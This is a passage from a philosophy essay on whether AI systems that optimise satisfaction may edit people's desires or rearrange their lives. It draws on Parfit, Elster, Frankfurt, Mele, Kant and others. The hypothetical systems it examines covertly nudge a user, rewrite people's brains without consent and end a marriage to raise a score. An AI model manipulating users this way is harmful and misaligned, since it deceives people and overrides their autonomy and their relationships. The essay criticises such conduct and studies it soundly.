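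This view is hard to defend because many good changes give people new desires. A child who learns to read acquires a taste for novels she would not otherwise have had, but on a strict version of the view, her enjoyment of them is no reason to teach her. Judging everything by a person's starting preferences can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, although he might have come to question them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant and that it should instead meet the standards of a good assistant.

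### What the desires were for

For an objective list theorist, whether the edit was bad for Ruth depends on which 40 desires the system removed. Parfit's examples of goods include developing one's abilities, knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of true beauty. Losing her desire to play the cello might therefore count against the edit if she would have made progress with it, but losing a desire to count the blades of grass on various lawns, like that of a man Rawls imagined, would not.

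Parfit's examples of bad things include being manipulated and being deprived of liberty or dignity, so the edit may be bad for Ruth in one respect whatever it removed. But enough of the goods on the list could outweigh the manipulation. Parfit supposes that the grass-counter could do important work in applied mathematics if he chose. The list alone gives a system a reason to edit him into a mathematician, and a system working from it might well do so.

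Parfit ends by combining the theories. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, love and the rest while strongly wanting just these things, and having them or wanting them has little value without the other. On this view, an edit that leaves Ruth indifferent to her husband is bad for her, even if she finds her indifference pleasant, while one that makes her love the work she already does well is good for her.

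### Sour grapes

People also adjust their desires to their circumstances without help from any machine. Jon Elster (1983) called the result an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes*, which takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. The title chapter presents this as a problem for utilitarians. By their measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't have them.

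The fox is wrong about the grapes, but Richard Holton observes in a 2016 preface to Elster's book that he might simply have stopped wanting them, which would have involved no mistake. Ruth is in this position. Elster has two objections to treating such a fox as well served. First, if desires adapt without limit, every policy satisfies them, so the instruction to satisfy desires is no guide to choosing between policies. Second, the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

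Elster doesn't condemn every adaptation. Stoics and Buddhists who want to want less, and train themselves to do so, are planning their own characters. The fox's preferences are changed by a drive, without his awareness. Ruth didn't plan her change, though the system planned it with great care, so on her side it looks more like the fox's.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. Rosa Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) recounts Nussbaum's conversations with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and saw nothing bad in this, because they had known nothing else. Nussbaum accepts that some adaptation is healthy, as when a child gives up wanting to fly like a bird and avoids a lifetime of frustration. She distinguishes the two cases using an account of the central goods that people have a right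 to expect. By that standard, a system that removed people's desire for schools would do them an injustice, but Ruth's cello is probably too minor to count.

Terlazzo objects that such a list can be disrespectful even if nobody is forced to live by it, because it denies the value of preferences that conflict with it. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Serene Khader similarly objects to theories on which oppression, or accepting oppressive norms, deprives people of autonomy. Khader argues that these theories imply that oppressed people's desires are not their own, which stigmatises those people and gives outsiders an excuse to overrule them. Khader describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose because girls who finish school can't find decent jobs, while marriage offers some security. The girl may dream of a career and still have judged her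 situation correctly, so outsiders who tried to raise her aspirations would have misunderstood the problem.

Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences. Her 2011 book describes them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, form under conditions that don't favour it, and might change if people examined them and had better conditions. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, replies that when she argues against the autonomy theories, she infers what these preferences are from premises about what it is acceptable to recommend. The objection seems logically right, because a description can be insulting and still be true.

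A preference created by a thorough edit would not meet the last part of Khader's definition. If a cello teacher moved to the village, a woman who had merely resigned herself might feel the old wish return, but Ruth would not. So the more completely a system changes someone, the less the result resembles an adaptive preference. Khader's warning still applies to Ruth. One can blame the system for what it did without treating her present desires as defective, and they deserve the same consideration as anyone else's.

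### "I'll be glad I did it"

That hearing would include Ruth's statement that she is glad. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows how such gladness can be sincere, and even reasonable, without giving anyone a reason to have made the change. She thinks that someone torn between working on a paper and seeing a film reasons well if they decide to work because they will be glad tomorrow that they did. But a fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she will love the child and be glad she had it. Even if her prediction is accurate, she should still wait.

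Both arguments seem to rest on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, people should prefer something now if they can foresee that they will reasonably prefer it later, when they will be no worse informed and no worse at judging. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth about a matter doesn't change. But a person's reasons for a preference can change. The young mother reasonably prefers a world with her child in it because she loves the child, even if she admits that waiting would have been wiser. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she lacks that reason.

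Harman makes the same argument about parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, they and their grown child may all reasonably be glad they did, because deafness will have shaped who the child became. Harman still thinks the parents should choose the implant. Unlike the case of the fourteen-year-old, this one relies on the view that deafness takes more from a life than it adds, which Harman acknowledges is controversial.

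In the example of the paper, tomorrow's gladness is only a sign that working really is the better choice. Harman therefore treats later gladness as evidence about which choice is better, and other facts can defeat that evidence. The gladness counts for nothing if it is unreasonable, comes from misleading information, or arises from love for someone the choice brought into one's life, or because one can no longer identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

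The last of these fits Ruth closely. She isn't confused or misinformed, but she can't see herself in a woman who longs to play the cello. If the system had left her alone, she would probably have been glad of that too. Asking which Ruth is gladder wouldn't help, because people can be gladder about the worse choice. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child but only mildly glad if she doesn't, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about a prudent decision. This counts against Parfit's way of settling the evening with *King Lear*, at least as a general rule.

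None of this proves that editing Ruth was a mistake. If the system had removed a craving for alcohol, her health and marriage would be evidence that she was better off, and nobody would need to rely on her approval.

### Choosing for a changed self

A defender of editing could point out that people often rely on later approval. Parents make children practise fractions, for example, in the hope that they will be glad of it as adults. It would be odd to give later attitudes no weight. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Yonatan Shemmer grants Parfit that future reasons sometimes have authority over what a person decides now.

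L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that the usual method of imagining each outcome and picking the best doesn't work for some choices. Becoming a parent may change what someone cares about most, and nobody can know beforehand what it will be like for them. Paul compares it to an offer to become a vampire, when every friend who has accepted is delighted. Their delight doesn't settle whether to accept, because becoming vampires may be what made them value being vampires. Paul suggests that a person might still choose such a change in order to discover who they would become. Ruth could accept an edit for that reason, but the system can't use it to make the choice for her.

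In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. Suppose Ruth rates her unedited life at 50 and the edited one at 20, while her edited self would rate the edited life at 100. On a simple version of the proposal, the edit comes out ahead if her edited self gets more than 37.5% of the weight. That may be a fair way for her to think about a new career. But if the system can make her edited self rate the new life at 1,000, about 3% of the weight is enough. The method is therefore much less reliable when someone else can choose what one of the selves will value.

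Education can meet this worry because people it hasn't changed also approve of it. Adults who never learned to read often wish they had, and those who did rarely regret it. Parfit's addict rejects the drug just as consistently, before and after becoming addicted. Parenthood is less clear. Many parents and many childless people are content with how things went, so the choice has to rest on something other than approval. Some people would regret either course. Carroll and colleagues borrow Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike a poet's life once he had it. In Ruth's case, the edited woman approves and the unedited one probably would not, so approval can't settle whether the edit was wrong.

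A critic who cares only about welfare can still object to the forged letters, the addictive drug and any edit that costs Ruth her love for her husband. But suppose the change were gentler. Her brother has died, no cello teacher will come, and the village has an excellent choir. Without asking her, the system turns her longing for the cello into a longing to sing and ends her hope for letters. She joins the choir, sings well and makes friends there. Her days feel better, more of her desires are fulfilled, she approves of her life as a whole, and she has more of the things on Parfit's list. A preference-affecting theorist could say that her new desires are no gain, but would struggle to find a loss. A list theorist could mention the manipulation, but would have to weigh it against years of music. Anyone who still thinks the system wronged her must object to how it changed her mind, first of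 all to the lack of her consent.

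## When does changing someone's mind violate their autonomy?

Whether a change of heart violates someone's autonomy seems to depend on how it comes about, so it helps to hold the result fixed and vary the method. Martin and Clare married twelve years ago. He is fond of her, but most evenings he would rather be in another room with a book. Over one spring he comes to enjoy her company much more. This could happen in at least five ways:

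- Argument. A friend tells Martin that he never asks Clare about her work and interrupts when she mentions it. He thinks this over, starts listening and finds her funnier than he remembered.
- A changed environment. The couple move to a flat with only one warm room. They spend their evenings in it together, and he gets to like this.
- A hidden nudge. His AI assistant holds back his messages after six o'clock and shows him old holiday photographs just before Clare comes home. It doesn't tell him why.
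- A drug taken by choice. He reads about a drug that makes people warmer towards those around them, talks to a doctor and takes it.
- A direct edit. A system alters his brain while he sleeps, without asking him.

By June, Martin wants the same thing in every case. Most people would presumably object to the edit and not to the friend. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) reports evidence that the public thinks the means of making people behave better matter morally. It is harder to say why they matter and how to judge the cases between the edit and the friend.

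### Endorsing one's own desires

On one influential view, autonomy depends only on how a person's current desires fit together. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished wanting something from wanting to have, or to act on, a certain desire. An unwilling addict takes a drug because he craves it, though he wants a different desire to move him. Frankfurt held that people have freedom of the will when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by. He was writing about free will, but philosophers have often used the idea as an account of autonomy.

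If Martin is glad to be a man who enjoys his wife's company, he passes this test in all five cases. Frankfurt accepted such results. He later wrote of a person who stands wholeheartedly behind his desires that "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*).

A system that edits people can easily get them to pass this test. Suppose Martin prides himself on needing nobody. If the system adds only the new enjoyment, he will feel about it much as the addict feels about his craving, and he will fail. If it also removes the pride and gives him a wish to be a devoted husband, he will pass, so he does better on the test when the system changes more of him. Frankfurt also requires that desires fit reasonably well with the rest of a person's psychology, but a capable system could arrange that too.

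The 1971 paper does allow that people may feel a lack of freedom when they realise that their desires match their wishes only by luck and not through their own doing. Martin might feel this if he learned about the edit, but he will not if nobody tells him.

### The history of a desire

Alfred Mele devised a case in 1995 against tests of autonomy that look only at a person's own mind, and *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* recounts Matt King's version of it. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly at her teaching and research. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and does only as much academic work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so a team of psychologists and neuroscientists finds that Ann's peculiar set of values drives her, and brainwashes Beth into having the same ones. Beth now endorses her work as fully as Ann does, so Frankfurt's test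 gives the same result for both. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not.

On this view, Beth lacks a history in which she had some control over her values. The team's edit bypassed her capacities for such control, which *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists as the capacities to assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Martin's friend, by contrast, appealed to Martin's capacities.

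In his later work Mele gives a more exact condition, though it concerns moral responsibility and not autonomy in general. It deals with extreme cases, such as an exceptionally kind woman who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. According to Mele, people do not act freely, and are not responsible for what they do, if four things are true:

- For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
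- They were responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which they did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed their values so that the act attracted them.
- Either the new values leave them unable to choose otherwise, or they could do so only because of other values that the manipulation implanted.

Martin's edit doesn't meet this condition because he always liked Clare's company a little. That doesn't make the edit acceptable, since Mele offers his conditions as sufficient for removing responsibility, not necessary. But the conditions don't cover a system that changed people slightly every night, because it would never transform them suddenly, however much they had changed after a year.

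Mele also describes Phil, a kind man who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and in the morning he goes as usual to help build a house for charity. Mele doubts that most readers would deny Phil credit for helping. So Martin may deserve credit for his new kindness to Clare even if the system wronged him by causing it.

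John Christman gives more weight to the person's own view of how their desires arose. On his account, a desire is someone's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on that history, provided nothing distorts the reflection. Christman's *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, extends the idea from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states.

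| How Martin changed | Does he endorse the desire? (Frankfurt) | Did the change bypass his judgement? (Mele) | Would he disown it on learning the history? (Christman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Changed environment | Yes | Partly, though he could notice and resist | Unlikely |
| Hidden nudge | Yes | Largely | He might laugh, or he might be furious |
| Drug taken by choice | Yes | Not when he decided, but perhaps while it works | Unlikely, since he knows already |
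| Direct edit | Yes, if the edit also changed what he endorses | Yes | Probably, unless the edit changed this too |

Christman's test explains why people disagree about nudges, because its answer can vary from person to person. It also faces a version of the problem that makes Frankfurt's test fail. The system could change Martin so that he doesn't mind strangers altering his brain. Christman's proviso is meant to exclude this, but applying it requires an account of which influences distort reflection. Not every outside influence can count as distorting, because parents and teachers also shape how people reflect.

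### Why upbringing is a problem

Martin's parents made everyone stay at the table until the slowest eater had finished. Nobody asked for his view, and by the time he was old enough to have one, he liked long dinners. If Beth's values are not her own because other people installed them, it is unclear why Martin's liking for long dinners is his own.

Garnett (2015) sets out the general form of this worry, which opponents raise against compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists already accept that natural forces may shape a person completely, so it is hard for them to explain why it should matter if a manipulator does so instead.

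Mele can reply that his condition only excludes a certain kind of history, and that a small child has no long-standing values for parents to erase. He supports this with Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence as an adult, with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, Mele thinks she could be responsible for her first act. The woman in Stephen's cell, who is five minutes old, might also be responsible for what she does if she can shed the values the AI gave her. But a rule against erasing values would also allow a cult to raise children from birth, so the historical accounts need something more.

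They could ask whether the influence damaged the person's psychological capacities. Sripada explains in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that many compatibilists think manipulated people seem unfree because manipulation has harmed these capacities. This test separates a decent upbringing, which builds the ability to question things, from the cult, which stunts it. A less welcome result is that the edit did not violate Martin's autonomy, since he can think about his marriage as well after it as before.

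Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), looks instead at the relationship between the person making the change and the person being changed, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Education works mostly through language. The educator treats the learner as a member, or future member, of a community in which people owe one another reasons, and must be ready to justify the lesson and perhaps change it. Biomedical intervention treats the person as an object to adjust, and is judged only by whether it works. Sparrow thinks this difference remains even if both leave the brain in exactly the same state.

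Parents often rely on bribes, habits and raised voices, so the contrast is less sharp than Sparrow suggests. Still, at forty, Martin can ask his mother why they had that rule about dinner, and he might persuade her that it was a bad one. The system could also explain that it made its edit so that he and Clare would both be happier, but he had no chance to dispute that reason beforehand.

Franklin and colleagues report two standards for separating persuasion from manipulation. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Ben Colburn, a philosopher, objects to hidden influences because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. The holiday photographs fail Colburn's standard, since Martin would explain his warmth towards Clare without mentioning them. A caption saying that the assistant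 had chosen the photographs to make him fonder of her would end the concealment. Yet Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about an influence and how it works.

Influence through words is not always persuasion either. A chatbot could spend an hour giving Martin reasons to stay in with Clare, choosing each sentence only for its likely effect on him. One rough test is how the speaker responds to a good objection. If Martin says that Clare belittles him at dinner, a decent friend will drop the argument, but a system scored on his enjoyment may try another.

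### Consent to being edited

The drug is the hardest of the five cases to place because it works like the edit, but Martin chose it, as he did the argument. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* objects to biomedical changes to moral emotions even when the subject agrees to them, because they bypass reasoning and make the subject a passive recipient. This seems too strong as a general rule. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. If a pill could bring this about, taking it would seem to be an exercise of autonomy.

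What the drug does also matters. If it helped Martin pay attention to Clare, his enjoyment would still depend on how she behaved, whereas a drug that made him enjoy the company of whoever sat opposite him would keep working even if she became cruel.

To give valid consent, Martin would first need information. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item would change someone's preferences could prompt for consent before showing it, much as films carry classifications to warn viewers. Martin would want to know how much his feelings would grow, how reliable the forecast was and what might fade, such as his pleasure in reading alone. He can't know beforehand what the new state will be like, as L. A. Paul argues about parenthood, but he can learn what happened to other people.

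He would also need to be free of pressure. His consent would be doubtful if his employer required the drug, and more doubtful if the system offering the edit had first made his evenings dull to create a need for it.

There must also be limits on the total change. Suppose Martin wants two evenings a week with Clare. He would accept an edit that made him want three but refuse one that made him want seven. Once he wants three, he would accept four, and so on. Five small edits bring him to seven with his consent at each step, even though he would have refused that result at the start. Similarly, Ashton and Franklin warn that a system bound to respect people's meta-preferences could change those first and then have permission for the rest.

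The last requirement is that the person can reverse the edit. Here consent to an edit differs most from ordinary medical consent. A patient who tries a drug for back pain can stop if it doesn't help, and the drug doesn't affect the judgement he uses to decide. Suppose Martin agrees to a month's trial and may stop whenever he likes. After a week he loves his evenings with Clare and can't imagine stopping. He is sincere, but the edit has helped to produce his decision to continue, so his approval is no more conclusive than Ruth's was.

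It would be safer for the edit to wear off by itself. At the end of the month Martin would be his old self again, would remember how it went, and could decide whether to repeat it. This has a drawback too, because the edited Martin, who enjoyed those evenings, may beg to keep his feelings and will lose them anyway.

People sometimes bind their later selves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Sparrow says that at worst such cases involve the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one, and that people have a right to this within limits. But the Sirens' song clouds Ulysses' judgement only briefly, and he holds the same values before and after it. Nothing suggests that Martin judges worse during the month than before it, so it is not obvious which self should prevail. A permanent edit makes this harder to settle, because only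 the edited man would be left to ask. The less reversible a change is, the more its justification has to depend on what the person knew and wanted beforehand.

### A machine that prevents only atrocities

The law restrains people without their individual consent, and most people accept this when it protects others. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) uses a thought experiment to ask whether the same reasoning could justify interfering with people's minds. The God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When a person is about to decide, or has just decided, to murder, torture or rape someone, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as lying and petty theft.

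*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends the idea with another of Frankfurt's arguments, from 1969. In the argument, a device in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly, but you decide rightly for your own reasons, so it never acts. You could not have decided otherwise, but you still seem to deserve credit. For the same reason, people who never come close to committing murder would be as free and praiseworthy under the God Machine as they are now. The few it stops would lose some freedom and the ability to commit the crime, but Persson and Savulescu think the victims' safety outweighs that loss.

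John Harris, the philosopher they were answering, had argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the reliable ways to improve people morally are education, upbringing and general improvements in thinking. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he replies that people can lose something valuable without noticing. He imagines that officials have secretly cancelled your passport, or that the machine has substituted sugar pills for the painkillers a dying man keeps in case he wants to end his life. He also asks whether he would be unharmed if the machine erased his knowledge of Italian overnight and he died before trying to speak it.

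These examples show that a hidden loss can be real, but they all concern options worth having. Persson and Savulescu deny that a right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities, and it is hard to see what an innocent person loses when torture becomes impossible. Harris is more convincing when he doubts that the machine would keep to its task. A machine able to judge people's intentions might reason its way to other projects, such as blinding children so that beauty could not tempt them.

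Sparrow objects to the God Machine's power over people, however well it uses that power. He draws on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in one's life at will. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still not free, because the master could give one at any time. The God Machine could use the same techniques on any other motive, so Sparrow concludes that it removes its subjects' freedom altogether.

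Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts the machine forbids, which would make the machine's power less like a master's. But under their proposal the assembly would not have the final say over the machine. Some acts would stay forbidden or permitted for ever, and the machine would interfere with any member about to vote to change their status.

*Objections to the God machine thought experiment* points out that, because the interventions are secret, people would also seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for refraining from terrible acts. On the Frankfurt-style argument, Martin deserves credit if the device stayed idle, but under the God Machine he could never know whether it had.

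There may also be a less intrusive way to protect the victims. In Yudkowsky's story, guards in the air prevent lethal violence without altering anyone's mind. They take away much the same ability as the God Machine would, but the would-be killer keeps his own thoughts and at least knows that something stopped him. The case for either kind of interference depends on there being a victim of a grave wrong. Clare may be disappointed that Martin prefers his book, but that is no reason to override his mind, so the argument for the God Machine does not justify an optimiser in editing people to satisfy preferences.

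### Making people better in secret

Parker Crutchfield goes further than Savulescu and Persson on secrecy. *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2018) argues that if governments ought to make everyone take a treatment that improves moral motivation, they ought to do so secretly. The argument assumes that the treatment is safe and effective, and that nothing else can prevent "ultimate harm", such as an engineered plague that kills most of humanity. Crutchfield suggests adding the treatment to vaccines or the water supply.

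Crutchfield treats the programme as a public health measure and compares a secret version with an open one. The secret version, Crutchfield argues, would give more protection and treat people more equally, because nobody could avoid it. It would also need no fines or prisons for those who refused, and nobody would suffer from knowing they had received it. Crutchfield concedes that the open version is better for transparency, and probably for trust and solidarity, but gives these values less weight.

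Crutchfield argues that keeping the treatment secret protects people's autonomy. On this view, autonomy requires independence from outside manipulation, and authentic desires. The treatment affects independence equally whether or not people know about it, and Crutchfield adds that unnoticed influences are common. In one experiment, people who had just found a coin in a phone booth were much more likely to post a stray letter. Secrecy helps with authenticity, because people who know that someone has altered their values will find it hard to embrace them, while people who don't know will embrace them easily.

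This has the same flaw as the editor's trick against Frankfurt's test. It counts a desire as authentic because the person accepts it, and then recommends whatever makes the person accept it. Christman's test gives the opposite result, because people who would disown their new values if they learned the truth do not become more autonomous when someone hides it from them. Crutchfield even grants that the new capacities are not in fact the person's own.

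Alexander Zambrano makes a similar objection in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*. According to *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* (Austin-Eames, 2023), Zambrano imagined an evil genius who secretly gives people immoral desires that they accept as their own, and Crutchfield replied that these desires would be authentic. Austin-Eames finds this reply very implausible and notes that it would make successful brainwashing authentic too.

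Zambrano also argued that people who know about a treatment can reject the values it gives them. Austin-Eames doubts this, because learning where a deep commitment came from does not enable anyone to give it up. The advantage of an open programme is that people can refuse the treatment beforehand and decide for themselves whether refusing is worth any punishment the state imposes.

Austin-Eames accepts that a large enough reduction in risk might justify the secrecy, but nobody knows how large the reduction would be. About 3% of people in the United Kingdom had refused a Covid vaccine by the summer of 2021. Disguising the vaccine as a flu jab would have reached them, but Austin-Eames thinks such a small gain would not have justified the deceit, or the damage if the public had found out.

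Crutchfield acknowledges that the argument can run in either direction. Anyone who thinks secret treatment is unacceptable can take its link to compulsory treatment as a reason to reject both.

### Deciding whom people live with

Suppose the system instead changes Martin's circumstances and leaves his mind alone. His evenings with Clare score badly, so it gets her employer to post her abroad and moves a more congenial companion into the flat next door. Martin misses Clare. He endorses this feeling, nobody implanted it, and he would not disown it on learning its history. By all three accounts his desire for her is autonomous, like the longing for Helen that Stephen feels on Mars.

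Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy depends on more than how a person's desires arise. An autonomous life also requires an adequate range of options and independence from the will of others. On that view, the system clearly interferes with Martin's autonomy and with Clare's. If autonomy depended only on how desires arise, one could say that the system has reduced Martin's freedom without affecting his autonomy. But then a system could respect autonomy perfectly while never letting anyone act on what they cared about most.

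Autonomy can't give Martin a right to Clare's company, however. If she had gone abroad because she wanted the job, he would have spent the same evenings without her and nobody would have violated his autonomy. But autonomy can cover the couple's freedom to decide the matter without a third party deciding it for them. Third parties already have some say. Employers transfer staff, and states refuse visas to husbands and wives, though many people think such refusals need a strong justification. A system that arranged relationships to raise a score would be making a decision that ought to be the couple's. Sparrow's point about domination also applies, since even a system that left every couple together would have power over them if it could part them whenever its forecast changed.

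Promises make the interference worse. Yudkowsky's AI knows that Stephen made promises to Helen and would not willingly break them, and gives this as its reason for ending the marriage without asking him. People who make a promise use their autonomy to limit it, by giving someone else a claim they can't cancel alone. A wedding vow is therefore like an edit in that an earlier self binds a later one. But a man whose feelings have changed can still remember why he made the vow, weigh it against what he wants now, ask his wife to release him, or break it and answer for that. If a permanent edit had removed his concern for the vow, he would have little reason to do any of this.

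So one person's consent may not be enough. If Martin agreed to an edit that cooled his feelings for Clare, he would have settled the matter only for himself, and she could fairly complain that he had arranged not to care about what he owed her. Stephen, by contrast, can't be blamed for his absence, since the AI made it impossible for him to go home, but he is still bound to Helen until she releases him. The AI's forecast that she won't wait for him does not release him, particularly as the AI caused the separation that it expects to make her give up.

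## Does respect for persons rule out exchanging one person for another?

Suppose Helen hears what has happened and releases Stephen from his vows. He has grown fond of the woman from the cell and chooses to stay with her. Nobody is now breaking a promise, yet the AI still treated Helen as a part it could swap for a better one. Explanations of what is wrong with that usually start from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which holds that persons have a worth that admits no equivalent. Kantians disagree about how much this protects any particular person.

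### Price and dignity

Kant starts by distinguishing persons from things. A thing has worth only if someone wants it, so umbrellas would have no worth if nobody had a use for them or liked how they looked. He thinks that if all worth were like this, no moral command could hold for everyone. He concludes that something must have worth regardless of what anyone wants, and he proposes that rational beings do, calling them ends in themselves. From this he derives the Formula of Humanity, which requires people always to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means the capacity to set goals and reason about them, so the formula applies equally to the woman in the cell and to Helen.

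The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, and the driver can agree to this because he earns a living from it. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender can't share this purpose, because the deception works only while he is unaware of it. Leaving people alone is also not enough to treat them fully as ends, which requires making their ends one's own as far as possible.

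Kant then contrasts price with dignity. Something has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, while wit, imagination and moods have what he calls an affective price, because people enjoy them. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. The AI gave Stephen a companion who was more beautiful than Helen and whose temperament suited him better. On this view, the new companion could be better than Helen in every such respect and still not be an equivalent for her. A satisfaction score assigns companions a price in Kant's sense, because ten points from one are as good as ten from another.

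In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Stephen Darwall separates two attitudes to explain how everyone can deserve equal respect even though some people deserve more of it than others. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. A judge can have no appraisal respect for a swindler and still owe him a fair trial. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci instead contrasts hierarchical with egalitarian respect. He argues that the hierarchical notion is the fundamental one and that Enlightenment thinkers, particularly Kant, made the decisive shift to equality. On either division, a system might be right to rate Helen at 6 as a companion and the new woman at 9, but those ratings would not change what it is allowed to do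 to Helen.

### An end that already exists

Velleman (1999) argues in *Love as a Moral Emotion* that dignity is a different kind of value from price and calls for a different response. This is a reply to a sceptic, who could say that dignity is just a very high price.

Velleman begins his argument with what it is to act for someone's sake. If you go to church or synagogue for the sake of your late mother, you may want some result, such as fulfilling her wish that you would go. But you want it because of her, and she is not a result you hope to bring about. He contrasts you with a stranger who once gave her his seat on the bus. The stranger did what she wanted and had no further aim. He may have had no feelings about her and just been in the habit of deferring to elderly ladies.

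A system that satisfies preferences resembles the stranger in that it does what people want, but not for their sake. So it can be indifferent between finding the old lady a seat and removing her wish to sit down.

The next step in the argument is that a person is an end that already exists, so nobody has to produce it, and the proper response is to value it as it is. Velleman thinks this kind of respect works mainly by holding people back from plans in which they would be tempted to use someone.

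This explains the contrast between price and dignity. Anyone choosing among possible results has to compare them, because they can't all come about. Two results can tie, which makes them equivalents, so results have prices. But a person who already exists is not one of the possible results. The AI treated Helen as one when it ranked her against other possible partners, and it would have made the same mistake if she had come top.

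Velleman thinks adults confuse children by telling them that they are irreplaceable because nobody else is quite like them. That reason is like a job description so specific that only one applicant fits it. It rules out replacements in practice but not in principle, and a system that could build people to order could make another person who fits. On his account, even an exact copy of Helen would not substitute for her, because her value calls for a response to her alone.

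People do sometimes have to choose between persons, however. Velleman considers a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Velleman thinks he should save her because of their commitments and shared history, not because she is worth more than the others. Daniel Callcut alters the case so that the man is captain of the ship and can save either his wife or a group of strangers. Callcut thinks the captain isn't permitted to save her, since he owes all his passengers fair treatment. If so, he has to count people, and it is hard to see how he could do that without comparing them in some way. But he need not think that the survivors make up for the person he leaves, and he is comparing rescues in an emergency he didn't create, whereas no emergency forces a system to separate couples who are contented enough.

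### Protecting reason or producing more of it

Some Kantians think respect requires more than restraint. Velleman quotes Paul Guyer, who holds that it requires "the preservation and promotion of freedom", and Thomas Hill, who holds that it includes helping others to set their own ends and pursue them rationally. Kant gives them some support in the *Groundwork*, where he writes that people who neglect their talents might preserve the humanity in themselves but would not further it, and asks them to do both.

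Velleman replies by citing a passage a few pages later, where Kant says we must think of this end only negatively, as one we should never act against. Velleman reads the duty to develop one's talents as a duty not to neglect them, because neglect would be an affront to the humanity one already has. He also thinks that anyone who sees rational nature as something to promote regards it like happiness, as one more result to bring about.

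The disagreement would matter to someone building an optimiser. Suppose the builder stops scoring people on satisfaction and scores them instead on how well they reason and set their own goals. A scores 6 and E scores 9. Replacing A with E raises the total by 3, as it might have done when the measure was satisfaction. Guyer and Hill need not accept the replacement. Preserving freedom presumably includes preserving A's, and one can't help A to pursue A's own ends by removing A. But then the rule that protects A is separate from the instruction to promote reason, and a builder who wrote down only that instruction would have left the protection out.

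On Velleman's reading, dignity limits which plans the system may consider and is not part of the score, so the system never compares the 6 with the 9. But a limit gives the system no reason to teach A anything or to protect A's mind from disease. Velleman can allow for such help, since one may want all sorts of results for a person's sake, but caring about A is much harder to specify than a score for reasoning.

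### The same respect for everyone

Robin Dillon, in *Respect And Care* (1992), makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Kantian respect treats people as interchangeable because it is "blind to everything about an individual except her rational nature". Helen and the woman in the cell both have a rational nature. If respect attends to nothing else, it seems to make no difference which of them one respects. Dillon proposes uniting respect with care, which attends to people as particular individuals. A note in *Respect And Care* adds that utilitarians can in a sense claim to respect persons too, because they take each one into account when calculating the overall good. Yudkowsky's AI could claim at least that, since it included everyone in its calculation.

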